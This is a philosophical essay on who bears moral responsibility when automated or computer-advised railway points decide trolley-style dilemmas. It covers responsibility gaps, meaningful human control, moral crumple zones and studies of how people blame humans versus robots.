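If diverting the train was permissible, nobody is to blame for diverting it in any of the three arrangements. A signaller who pulled the lever, whether unaided or advised, would have made a justified choice. In the automatic case, the designer wrote a justified rule, the company installed it, and the inspector had no reason to object. There can be a gap in blame only when the choice of track was wrong, because otherwise there is no wrong to blame anyone for.

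Even if Thomson's later view extends to the signal box and diverting is wrong, there may be no responsibility gap. The designer of the fixed-rule machine wrote a wrongful rule knowing what it would do, and the company installed the machine understanding the rule, so it is easy to blame them both. Blame is hard to assign only when nobody could have foreseen the controller's choice.

Even when diverting the train was right, the dead man's relatives may be left without an answer they are owed. Sparrow wants someone who can be punished, but he also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. He treats this as part of respecting even an enemy. Relatives have the same claim when the death was justified.

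A signaller can explain the decision afterwards. If the computer followed a fixed rule, the designer and the company can also explain it fairly well, because they can produce the rule, their reasons for adopting it, and a record of what the cameras detected. This may be better evidence than a frightened person's memory of twenty seconds. A company that installed a trained controller can explain why it bought the system and how well the system did in tests, but it may not be able to explain why the controller sent the train onto the side track that day. So there may be nobody who can explain the decision, even if the train took the right track and nobody is to blame.

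A kind of regret may also be missing. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any onlooker because he did it. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. People will rightly try to comfort the driver by telling him he isn't to blame, but they would think a little less of him if he agreed too readily and drove on untroubled.

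A signaller who rightly diverts the train has even more cause for agent-regret, because she knew when she pulled the lever that the man would die. She might go to his funeral or write to his widow. The computer, on the usual assumptions, can't feel any such regret, and the designer may never hear of the accident. In one of Danielson's surveys, a student wrote that it would be nice if a driverless car that had accidentally killed a small child could express sorrow and apologise to the family, as a driver would. A language model could write a moving apology in seconds, but the family would have little reason to value it.

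It isn't obvious that a railway should want anyone to feel agent-regret. It is painful, it can ruin the life of somebody who did nothing wrong, and it doesn't bring the dead man back. But it may matter to his family that someone who played a part in his death regrets having done so. The designer's rule caused his death, so she has grounds for agent-regret if she learns what happened. A company could make sure she learns of it and send someone senior to see the family.

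### When the cameras miscount

Now suppose that it is raining, with one worker on the main track and five on the side track. Four of the five are standing behind a parked wagon, and four jackets are hanging on a fence beside the main track. The cameras miss the four hidden workers and register the jackets as people, so they detect five people on the main track and one on the side track. The fixed-rule machine diverts the train and kills five people, whereas only one would have died if it had done nothing. In Danielson's survey, some respondents blamed the people on the track, but here all six workers are where their work orders put them.

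Who is to blame depends on why the cameras miscounted. If the company skipped the lens cleaning that the manual required, the company is to blame. If the designer tested the cameras only in dry weather, she was negligent, and so was the inspector if he noticed and approved the system anyway. If the supplier had warned that the cameras were unreliable in rain, responsibility moves to the company by Sparrow's own reasoning, since he thinks that when manufacturers disclose a limitation, the risk falls on those who deploy the machine anyway. In each case, somebody had enough control over the system, and could have known enough about the problem, to be held responsible.

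There may also be no large failing. Perhaps the company cleaned the lenses monthly when weekly would have been better, the designer included a few rainy scenes but none with jackets on a fence, and the inspector visited one junction in ten. Each choice was reasonable, yet changing any one of them might have saved the five. Coeckelbergh (2010), in *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic*, objects to the usual practice of holding particular individuals or organisations fully responsible for engineering disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In his view, many people contribute to what a technology does, without fully controlling it or knowing its consequences for certain.

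If nobody was careless, nobody is to blame. But the same could be true with a human signaller, who might look out through the same rain, mistake the jackets for people and pull the lever. Her ignorance would excuse her if she had looked as carefully as she could in twenty seconds. So a miscount for which nobody is to blame doesn't show that automation has created a gap in blame.

Automation creates a responsibility gap only where a human who did the same thing would be at fault. A signaller who never looks at the side track because nobody has ever been working there is careless, and if she kills five people as a result, she is to blame. A trained computer controller might learn to ignore the side-track camera for much the same reason, and thorough, sensible testing might not reveal it. This is the strongest case for a responsibility gap on the railway, because the controller fails in the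 same way as the careless signaller but no person has been careless.

This is probably a narrow case. Covering the camera to see whether the output changes is an obvious test, and once engineers know that controllers can develop such behaviour, a designer who doesn't check for it is negligent. Stricter testing standards would prevent some failures and make designers blameworthy for others that would otherwise be blameless. They can't remove the problem entirely, because engineers can't test for faults that nobody has thought of.

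Apart from any blame, the company still owes the five families an explanation, and it should be able to tell them what the cameras recorded and what it has changed at its other junctions. The designer and the technicians also have reason to feel agent-regret, and more of it than after a correct diversion, because the rule they relied on killed the people it was meant to save.

### Handing over tragic choices

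Most writers on responsibility gaps want to close them or deny that they exist. Danaher thinks that people should sometimes welcome them, for these reasons:

1. Some choices are tragic, meaning that they set moral claims against each other in such a way that any decision leaves a valid claim unmet.
2. People who make such choices suffer guilt and regret, and others often blame them unfairly, whatever they decide.
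3. Handing the choice to another person merely moves the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, spare other users the sight of traumatic material by looking at it themselves.
4. A machine can make the choice without suffering.
5. So handing a tragic choice to a machine can relieve people of the burden, provided that nobody then insists on tracing responsibility back to them.

Danaher includes trolley-like car crashes among the tragic choices. He uses an argument from Williams to show that a conflict can remain even when it has an answer. This is a reply to anyone who thinks the points case is sad but not tragic because five lives clearly outweigh one. If a man believes he was married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, nothing remains of his old belief. But if he wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York, and chooses Aruba, he can still wish he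 had seen New York. Williams thought conflicting duties were more like the two trips. The side-track worker's claim not to be killed remains even though five other people had claims too.

Danaher would hand over only tragic choices, and only to a reliable system that takes account of the competing moral claims. He also worries that people who delegate too much will lose the habit of moral thinking. And he concedes that a company might use its machine to escape responsibility, as Facebook did when it blamed the complexity of its advertising system for letting advertisers target anti-Semites.

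Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegating a decision removes any responsibility for it. In a hospital example that Danaher adapts from him, managers let a machine decide how to divide a budget among treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, so choosing a machine to do it shouldn't excuse them. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the delegated choice is fraught. Two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field may sensibly send the dispute to an arbitrator without being responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line.

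This answer doesn't fit the fixed rule, because the farmers don't know what the arbitrator will decide, while a railway company that installs the rule knows that its machine will kill one person to save five. The company has itself made the tragic choice in advance and left the machine only to move the points. To be in the farmers' position, it would need a system whose trade-offs it couldn't see. Danaher accepts this and thinks opaque systems may sometimes be preferable for that reason. But he also wants people to be confident that the system takes the moral claims into account, and they can hardly check that without deciding for themselves what it ought to do when five people are on one track and one is on the other. An opaque system would also leave the company unable to tell the side-track worker's family why he died.

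Letting the computer decide spares the signaller a choice that might have haunted her. An engineer who has a year to think and colleagues to consult is probably better able to bear that choice. This part of the benefit remains even if people still hold the engineer and her company responsible.

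## Who is responsible when a human follows a computer's advice

A railway can have the computer advise a signaller, who then sets the points herself. If somebody dies, the company can name her as the person who set them. How responsible she is depends partly on the computer's advice and how much of the decision was left to her.

### Facts, recommendations, defaults and orders

Suppose the screen shows "five people on the main track, one on the side track". This is factual advice. The signaller has to decide whether to believe the count, and then whether five deaths are worse than one and whether she may act on that judgement.

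If the screen shows only "divert", the advice is at least partly moral, because even a recommendation based on a count of people requires some assumption about what matters. The signaller still decides whether to follow it, but she may not know what she is agreeing to, since the advice might be based on comparing the numbers of people or on protecting the more expensive track.

The computer could also act by default. The screen shows "diverting in ten seconds" beside a button marked "cancel", and the motor moves the points unless the operator presses it. She only has to decide whether to step in. If she is looking out of the window, the computer diverts the train without her having decided anything.

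An order may look exactly like a recommendation on the screen, but the rule book requires the operator to obey an order. She can still refuse, though she would be disobeying her employer.

| What the computer provides | What moves the points | What the signaller has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Her lever | Whether the facts are right and what to do about them |
| A recommendation | Her lever | Whether to trust it and follow it |
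| A default with a veto | The motor, unless she cancels | Whether to step in |
| An order | Her lever | Whether to disobey |

Engineers have a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that makes every decision without human input. The scale classifies what the machine does, so it can't distinguish a recommendation from an order, which differ only in how the company treats a signaller who refuses.

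The kind of advice also affects what excuse a signaller has if it is wrong. Aristotle held that someone who gives a thirsty person a drink, not knowing that it is poisoned, acts involuntarily. A signaller who reasonably trusts a computer's false count of the people on the tracks is in much the same position. Bad moral advice is a weaker excuse. If she can see five people on the side track and one on the main track, and the screen shows "divert", she can work out that following the advice would kill five people to spare one.

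### The argument that the person at the lever is fully responsible

Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022), in *Blame It on the AI?*, consider an "artificial moral advisor", an app that gives its user personalised moral advice. In their example, Adam has to decide what doctors should do for his father, Zack, who is in a coma. If they do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they treat him, he may live another ten years in poor health. Adam follows the app's advice. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that Adam is fully responsible for the outcome and the app isn't responsible at all.

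Applied to the signal box, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if she caused it by something she started and controlled, acted without coercion, knew the relevant facts and could judge the moral significance of what she was doing.
2. A signaller who pulls the lever on a computer's advice meets all four conditions, since the advice doesn't move her hand.
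3. The computer doesn't meet them, so it can't take over any of her responsibility.
4. So the signaller is fully responsible.

Whether a signaller meets the conditions depends on how the railway has set up her job. Imagine three signallers, Ada, Ben and Carl, in different signal boxes. Nobody is to blame for following advice that was right, so suppose the advice is wrong. The computer recommends diverting a train from the main track, where there is one worker, to the side track, where there are five, and all three signallers pull the lever.

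Ada works on a much longer line and has ten minutes. She has the camera pictures and the work orders, and she can phone everybody except the people on the tracks. She meets all four conditions. If she pulls the lever without looking at the pictures, she is to blame for five deaths, and the computer's recommendation is hardly an excuse. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that an adviser that helps people understand their situation may even increase their responsibility. This seems true of Ada, because she could have learned far more than an unaided signaller.

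The company has trained Ben to pull the lever when a light comes on, and he has two seconds to act. He causes the deaths, but he doesn't know who is on either track and has no time to find out. He has the general capacity to judge right and wrong, which is all that the condition about moral judgment strictly requires, but he can't use it in two seconds. Constantinescu and colleagues accept that a person who is normally a full moral agent can fall short on a particular occasion and so be less responsible. The claim that the signaller meets all four conditions is therefore false in Ben's case.

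Carl has the usual twenty seconds and can see both tracks, but the company dismisses any signaller who overrides the computer. Constantinescu and colleagues say people aren't fully responsible for what they do under coercion. But on their reading of Aristotle, compulsion excuses someone only if the pressure is more than a human being can resist, the act does less harm than refusing would, and the person takes no pleasure in it. People can bear to lose a job, and four extra deaths are worse than a dismissal. So Carl is to blame, though probably less than someone who had nothing to lose by refusing. If the company had threatened to kill his family, he would have a much better excuse.

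The company is also to blame for Carl's choice, because it set the penalty. In a similar example from Bernard Williams, a captain tells a visitor called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else the captain will have all of them shot. Kamm traces the responsibility to the captain, who created the choice. Nobody created the runaway train in this way, but the company made Carl choose between his job and the workers' lives.

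A person can be fully responsible without being the only one responsible. If two people carry a stolen piano down the stairs, each is responsible for the whole theft. Likewise, Ada can be fully to blame for not checking, and the designer can also be to blame for selling a system that confuses the tracks.

### Whether the adviser can share the responsibility

A human colleague who shouted "divert!" could share the blame, but according to Constantinescu and colleagues, a computer can't, because it doesn't set its own purposes and can't change the data and preferences people have given it. They add that the user always decides whether to act on the advice.

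That last reason doesn't hold when the computer acts by default, because then it moves the points unless somebody stops it. The reason is also weaker for the signaller than for Adam. Adam's app works from the values he entered, so he applies his own moral outlook when he follows its advice. The computer in the signal box applies values that the company or the designer chose, not the signaller, though she is responsible for following them if they are bad.

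This is a reason to look at the people who made the adviser, but it doesn't show that the computer itself is responsible. Wasserziehr warns in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to avoid responsibility. They can also avoid it when everyone concentrates on the signaller.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person working with an automated system can end up taking the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology.

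One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and misleading readings made the operators think there was too much water. They shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but plant managers had known for weeks about the filter trouble that set off the accident, and the designers had built a control room that didn't show the operators what they needed to know.

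The same thing happened after the self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

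Not every automated system turns its operator into a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Patients' complaints of pain were the only sign the technicians had, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is widely publicized right away and they seem to have been able to prevent it.

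Ben fits this description. A recording of him pulling the lever could be on the news that evening, while engineers might take months to find the fault in the program. Carl is also at risk, because the company can truthfully say he had the power to override, and may not mention what would have happened to him if he had used it. Ada had real control, so blaming her is a mistake only if people never ask about the designer.

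Elish says plainly that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and she doesn't claim that the operators in her other examples did nothing wrong. Her idea is a useful warning that people may put the blame in the wrong place, but it doesn't give a way to work out where the blame belongs.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a more precise test. Campaigners and governments had been demanding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without explaining in detail what it meant. Having a person present isn't enough, because that person might only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on, which is Ben's job. The paper proposes two necessary conditions.

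The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant facts and human moral reasons. One can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. A program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies would fail this test, because it was really detecting the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. The controller that steers trains away from orange jackets would fail in the same way.

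The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The usual example of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

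Ada's arrangement can meet both conditions if she understands the computer and uses her ten minutes. Ben adds nothing to tracking. He pulls the lever whenever the light comes on, whoever is on the tracks, so his arrangement responds to the facts only as well as the computer does.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the system to respond to the reasons of a designer or a legislator instead of those of the person operating it. So a fixed-rule machine with nobody in the signal box could be under meaningful human control if it works reliably and its designer understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Ben's box might not be under meaningful human control, even though a human operates the lever.

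The penalty stops Carl's own reasons from having much effect. But the system may still track the company's reasons, if the company knows about the errors and prefers obedience anyway. Control in this sense doesn't have to be morally good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is therefore to blame. The same would be true of Carl's employer.

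Adding a human step can even create a responsibility gap. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is. On the railway, an engineer might know that the cameras fail in heavy rain and assume that the signaller will catch the mistakes. The signaller knows that she will have to answer for any deaths, but nobody has told her that the cameras fail in heavy rain. Each has half of the understanding that tracing requires. If the railway had no signaller, the engineer couldn't assume that one would catch the mistakes.

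Van den Hoven has argued that before pilots rely on a system, they have a duty to check whether it will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If Ben knew that he would have only two seconds, he may be responsible for accepting the job. But he can't inspect the program himself, and designers have a corresponding duty to make such checks possible. If the company told him that the light was always right, the company is responsible instead.

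### Following the computer without checking

Ada's failure to look at the pictures may be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. If the computer has been right every day for ten years, checking it feels pointless, so she needn't have been lazy. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware of what is going on as automation increases, and that people's skills decline when a machine takes over their work.

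The bias makes it harder to say who is at fault. Ada ought to have checked, but a company that puts a person in front of a nearly perfect machine can expect her attention to wander. If it relies on her to catch rare mistakes, it should give her practice, for example through drills in which the advice is wrong. People may defer to human advisers just as readily. In experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that AI and human advice had similar effects on moral choices.

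However, trusting a computer's advice without checking it is not always bias. How much checking is enough depends on whether the check is likely to find an error and on what the signaller would do if she doubted the advice.

### Doing right because the computer said so

Suppose the five are on the main track again and the computer correctly advises diverting the train. A signaller who diverts it only because the screen shows "divert" does the right thing, but some philosophers would say her action still lacks something. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys explanations of why it can seem wrong to take someone else's word on a moral question. In an earlier article, Hills gave the example of Eleanor, who realises that eating meat raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend and accepts the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong.

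Hills and the philosopher Sarah McGrath have both argued that acting on someone's word in this way falls short. Their reasoning can be applied to the signaller:

1. An action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. What makes it right to divert the train is that this saves five people at the cost of one, and not that a computer recommended it.
3. A signaller who relies on the bare word "divert" doesn't grasp those reasons.
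4. So her action lacks full moral worth, even though it is right.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people rely on moral advice all the time and are often right to. An engaged couple may not trust themselves to judge whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money towards the wedding, so they ask a friend. Thinking longer by themselves might only produce better excuses. In another example, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child. This is disturbing only because he doesn't already know the answer, and since he doesn't, he is right to phone.

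McGrath also worries that nobody can check independently whether someone is a moral expert. Sliwa answers that people can't check their own moral judgment independently either, so this is no reason to prefer it. She adds that people are to blame if they ignore an adviser they believe to be more reliable, and even more so if they do it to keep the moral credit for themselves. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes the related point that relying on someone's word may be less than ideal without being bad, and that a person wouldn't necessarily do better by disregarding it.

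Sliwa is surely right that saving the five workers matters more than letting the signaller reach her own conclusion. But her defence doesn't extend to questions on which thoughtful and well-informed people disagree. She thinks one person's word can't settle such a question, because somebody else, equally reliable in general, would have given the opposite answer. Philosophers do disagree about whether a bystander may turn the trolley, so a signaller who really doesn't know whether she may kill one person to save five can't settle it by reading "divert" on a screen. Another company's computer might have shown "leave", a problem that doesn't arise with factual advice.

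Sliwa also describes a woman who always asks her mother for advice on hard decisions and then blames her when they turn out badly. The daughter isn't trying to find out what is right. A railway company does much the same if it buys an adviser mainly to have something to blame after an accident.

The computer could help by giving reasons for its recommendation. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that the listener merely defers to from cooperative testimony, which can be a source of moral understanding. If the screen shows "divert: five on the main track, one on the side track, no one can escape", the signaller can see for herself why diverting might be right. The stated reasons may not be what produced the recommendation, as with the language model that explains its choice afterwards, but they can still be good reasons to act on if she can confirm the facts.

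Understanding the reasons also matters afterwards, because the signaller is answerable to the side-track worker's family. "The computer told me to" explains why she pulled the lever but doesn't justify it. *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, also discusses the risk that people who depend on machines for moral advice will lose the ability to judge for themselves. It argues that an adviser improves people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally, not by merely telling them what to do. That matters more for everyday decisions than for runaway trains, which few signallers will ever see.

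### When overriding the computer saves lives

The points case assumes that the computer and the signaller are equally accurate. If their accuracy differs, a human step can save lives or lose them. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 runaways, each with five people on one track and one on the other. The right track is the one with one person on it, and the computer picks it 95 times.

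With only two tracks, every override either corrects an error or creates one. If the signaller overrides the computer *n* times and corrects an error in *c* of those cases, the train takes the right track 95 + *c* − (*n* − *c*) = 95 + 2*c* − *n* times. She improves on the computer only if more than half of her overrides correct errors.

| Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors created | Right track, out of 100 | Deaths |
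|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 120 |
| 5, all on errors | 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6, mostly on errors | 4 | 2 | 97 | 112 |
| 10, including every error | 5 | 5 | 95 | 120 |
| 10 at random | 0.5 on average | 9.5 on average | 86 on average | 156 on average |

The computer makes only five errors, so overriding it ten times can't improve the result, even if she corrects all five. If she chooses the ten at random, on average she corrects half an error and reverses nine and a half good choices, and 36 more people die than if she had left the computer alone.

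A skilled operator can still make the results worse by overriding the computer. Suppose the computer picks the right track 95 times in 100, and she would pick it 90 times in 100, whether or not the computer is wrong. If she overrides it whenever she disagrees, she corrects 4.5 of its 5 errors on average but spoils 9.5 of its 95 good choices, leaving 90 right choices. If she caught four of every five errors, she would improve on the computer's results only if she wrongly overrode fewer than about 4% of its good choices.

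She can do better if she overrides only when she has information that the computer lacks. For example, she should override if she can see that four of the "people" on the main track are jackets on a fence. Aviation has a similar policy. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, pilots defer by default to the collision avoidance system in split-second emergencies, but they may overrule it in certain circumstances, such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system.

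A signaller who believes it is wrong to kill one person to save five would reject the scoring. When the five are on the main track, she thinks she should leave the points alone, so a choice scored as an error in the table may be deliberate. The calculation can show how many more people will die if she refuses to divert the train, but not that she is wrong to refuse. If the railway thinks diverting is required, it should find out about her objection before putting her in charge of the points.

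### What a human step is worth

If letting a signaller overrule the computer whenever she disagrees reduces the number of right choices in 100 runaways from 95 to 90, then 20 more people die. There are real benefits to having somebody who has considered the people on the tracks and can explain the choice to their families, but it would be hard to tell the families of the 20 that their relatives died so that a human could make the decision. If the six workers drew lots for their places each morning, they would all have a selfish reason to prefer the more accurate arrangement.

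The railway can get much of the benefit with less harm if, before any train breaks away, people decide on the rule, test the cameras and name somebody to answer for the results. In Ada's box, a signaller who looks for faults that the computer is known to miss can also save lives. If the human and the computer are equally accurate, a human step may do no harm, and then even a modest preference for having a person consider the man on the side track could decide the matter.

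Ben's step has almost no value. He can't correct an error in two seconds, he may pull the lever too late, and he will probably get the blame. Carl could correct errors, but the company has made sure he won't. If it intends to punish every override, it might as well connect the motor, so that nobody mistakes Carl for the person who made the decision.

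## How people judge a human and a machine that make the same choice

Most people will give a computer some blame when a researcher asks, whether or not it can deserve any. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports that about two thirds of participants in several studies had no trouble blaming a robot for its decision in a moral dilemma. The rest objected, for example, that a robot has no moral compass or only follows its programmers. Psychologists can therefore tell one group that a human chose who would die, tell another that a robot made the same choice, and compare the two groups' judgments. Someone who opposes automatic points can still think that the computer chose the right track, so these comparisons don't measure whether people want a machine to have the job at all.

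### A runaway train in a coal mine

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) introduced the story that many of these experiments use. In a coal mine, a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting the rail system. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering, and will hit a wall and kill them if it stays on its track. Switching it onto a side rail would save the four but kill a miner working there, who is wearing a headset to protect him from the noise of a power tool.

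This scenario differs slightly from the points case. The four people are on the train rather than in front of it, and the repairman works for the mine but isn't in charge of its trains. The robot also seems to be a mobile machine standing at the switch, unlike the computer in the signal box.

Participants make up to three kinds of judgment. Before they learn what the repairman or robot does, they sometimes make a norm judgment by saying whether it is permissible to switch the train. After they read whether the agent switched it, they say whether that decision was morally wrong and rate blame on a slider from none to the most possible. Each person usually judges only one agent making one decision. A norm judgment concerns only what the agent may or should do. Blame also depends on why the agent broke the norm and whether there was an excuse, so people could hold a human and a robot to the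 same norm and still blame one more than the other for breaking it.

In two online experiments with 316 people altogether, Malle and colleagues found that participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner. They also blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, give these figures for the second experiment:

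| Agent and decision | Called it morally wrong | Average blame (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human switches the train | 49% | 60 |
| Human does nothing | 15% | 12 |
| Robot switches the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

People blamed the robot more for switching the train than for doing nothing, although fewer of them called switching wrong. This does not fully fit the impression that people wanted robots to save the larger number and humans not to switch the train.

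The story also had a flaw, which Scheutz and Malle acknowledge. A reader could take the single miner's death as a side effect of switching the train, or think that hitting him slowed the train down. In the second reading, the agent uses the miner's body to save the others, which many people find harder to accept. Participants may have read the story one way when the agent was a human and the other way when it was a robot.

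Scheutz and Malle therefore wrote a version in which the collision clearly slows the train, and gave it to 199 people. The difference between human and robot disappeared. Overall, 36% said switching the train was wrong and 16% said doing nothing was wrong. Average blame was about 42 for switching and 22 for doing nothing. Scheutz and Malle had also put more emphasis on saving the four, so they couldn't tell which change had mattered.

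Each participant then judged the other agent in the same situation, and the order made a large difference. Among people who judged the human first, 14% said it was wrong for him to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. A signaller's reputation might therefore depend partly on whether newspapers compare her with a machine.

### The machine people have in mind

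Participants who read about a "state-of-the-art repair robot" have to imagine what it looks like. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings of the agent to the story. Depending on the group, the agent was a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary artificial intelligence that watched the mine through surveillance cameras.

The first experiment had 633 participants. On average, they blamed the human more for switching the train (47.9) than for doing nothing (27.8). They also blamed the humanoid robot and the stationary AI more for switching, but they blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing (31.4) than for switching (24.0). Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find the sacrifice more acceptable from a robot only if it looks like a machine.

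The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The human and the mechanical robot differed significantly, but the comparison between the two robots gave a p-value of 0.11. If appearance made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time, and psychologists usually look for less than 5%. A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the pattern, since participants blamed every kind of agent more for switching the train than for doing nothing.

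In a third experiment, 423 people read a version of the story in which the agent can stop the train by dropping a heavy cart through a chute. With no picture, participants blamed the human much more for acting (53.0) than for doing nothing (22.3), but rated the robot's blame at about 26 either way. Malle and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.031 for this difference between the human and the robot, which matches a one-sided test, but the usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. With pictures, the mechanical robot again got a little more blame for doing nothing, but the contrast with the human had a p-value of 0.08.

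Of the four agents, the stationary AI most resembles the computer in the signal box, and people didn't treat it like the mechanical robot. In the third experiment, 45% of those who saw its picture refused to blame it at all, compared with 26% for the two robots. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people have no clear idea of an "AI" and rely instead on a general sense of right and wrong. Findings about a repair robot may therefore not apply to a program that moves the points.

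The wording of the scenario also affected people's judgments. Half the participants in the first experiment read that the agent had to decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", while the others read about directing it "toward the single miner". Mentioning the miner removed the difference in how people judged the human and the mechanical robot. A railway's press release and a newspaper headline about the same accident could easily differ as much in their wording.

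People may also judge a machine differently depending on what they think it can do. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) found that people judge a machine more as they would a human if they credit it with more agency (roughly the capacity to plan and act), but not if they credit it with more experience (the capacity to feel). People might therefore judge a computer more as they would a human if it discussed the options before choosing a track than if it only counted people, even if its choice was the same.

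### Similar norms, different blame

The evidence that people want different things from humans and robots in this dilemma has weakened since 2015. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed data from the original study and found that 73.5% of participants thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train, compared with 65.4% for the human. With only 127 people, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). In later American replications, participants applied indistinguishable norms to humans and robots.

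The difference in blame held up better, but it narrowed. Komatsu and colleagues report that, across a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, people blamed the human less than the robot for doing nothing. They blamed both about equally for sacrificing the one miner, so the robot no longer got credit for being willing to do so.

Komatsu and colleagues tested whether this was peculiar to Americans. They gave a translation of the story to Japanese adults and analysed answers from 503 of them. Then they ran the chute version in both countries, with 712 Japanese students and 422 American online workers in the final analysis. Average blame was:

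| Experiment and decision | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, switches the train | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Japan, does nothing | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Both countries, opens the chute | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Both countries, does nothing | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In both experiments, a robot that did nothing got eight or nine points more blame than a human who did nothing. In the second experiment, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much people's judgments varied. That difference wasn't statistically significant in the American sample alone.

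Komatsu and colleagues also looked separately at people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then read that the agent left it closed. In both countries, these participants blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human. The researchers take these participants to see inaction as violating a norm. That is too strong a conclusion, because the participants had said only that opening the chute was permissible, not that it was required.

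In Japan, norms did differ for the robot and the human, with 64.7% thinking it permissible for the robot to switch the train and 54.8% for the human. In the chute version, the figures were 50.6% and 39.7%, while Americans were about equally permissive towards both (54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human). Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this because relationships in Japan tend to last longer, which may make people more reluctant to let one person sacrifice another but shouldn't affect their view of a robot. However, the Japanese students were 21 years old on average and the Americans about 37, so age may explain part of the difference.

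The first experiments on this dilemma suggested that people expect a robot to be more utilitarian than a human. Ten years later, the better-supported view is that people hold both to similar norms but blame humans less for choosing not to act. This is how *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarises thirteen studies that Malle, Scheutz, Komatsu and others published in *Cognition* in 2025.

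### Going easier on the human

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can more easily imagine themselves in the human's place than in the robot's, and so find the human's choice easier to justify. Almost anyone can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to kill a man, but it is harder to imagine what would stop a robot from killing him.

If this is right, people can apply one norm to both agents and blame them differently without being inconsistent. A signaller who leaves the points alone because she can't bring herself to kill a colleague has an excuse that a computer lacks. But participants read only that the repairman *decided* not to switch the train, so they had to imagine any horror or hesitation themselves. They may have blamed the robot more because they didn't imagine it feeling either.

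Sympathy also doesn't explain why people blamed the human about as much as the robot for switching the train. He faced the same terrible choice whether he switched it or not. Perhaps people can imagine holding back more easily than pulling the lever. Or they may think a machine is there to do a job, so one that does nothing seems broken. The averages fit both explanations.

It is also unclear what participants mean by blame. In the Japanese experiment, 35.3% thought it was impermissible for the robot to switch the train. Even if all of them had given it the maximum blame of 100 and everyone else had given it none, average blame for switching would have been 35.3, but it was 36.3. So some participants almost certainly blamed the robot for doing what they had called permissible. They may have meant only that it brought about the miner's death. In the first experiment with drawings, participants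 blamed the human more when he switched the train but also rated him as more intelligent and trustworthy. People can blame someone in this sense without thinking the person did anything wrong.

A railway shouldn't choose its rule just to attract the least blame. In both of Komatsu and colleagues' experiments, the robot got less blame on average for doing nothing than for saving the four. A company that cared only about blame might therefore program its computer to leave the points alone, even though most Americans in these studies thought intervening was permissible.

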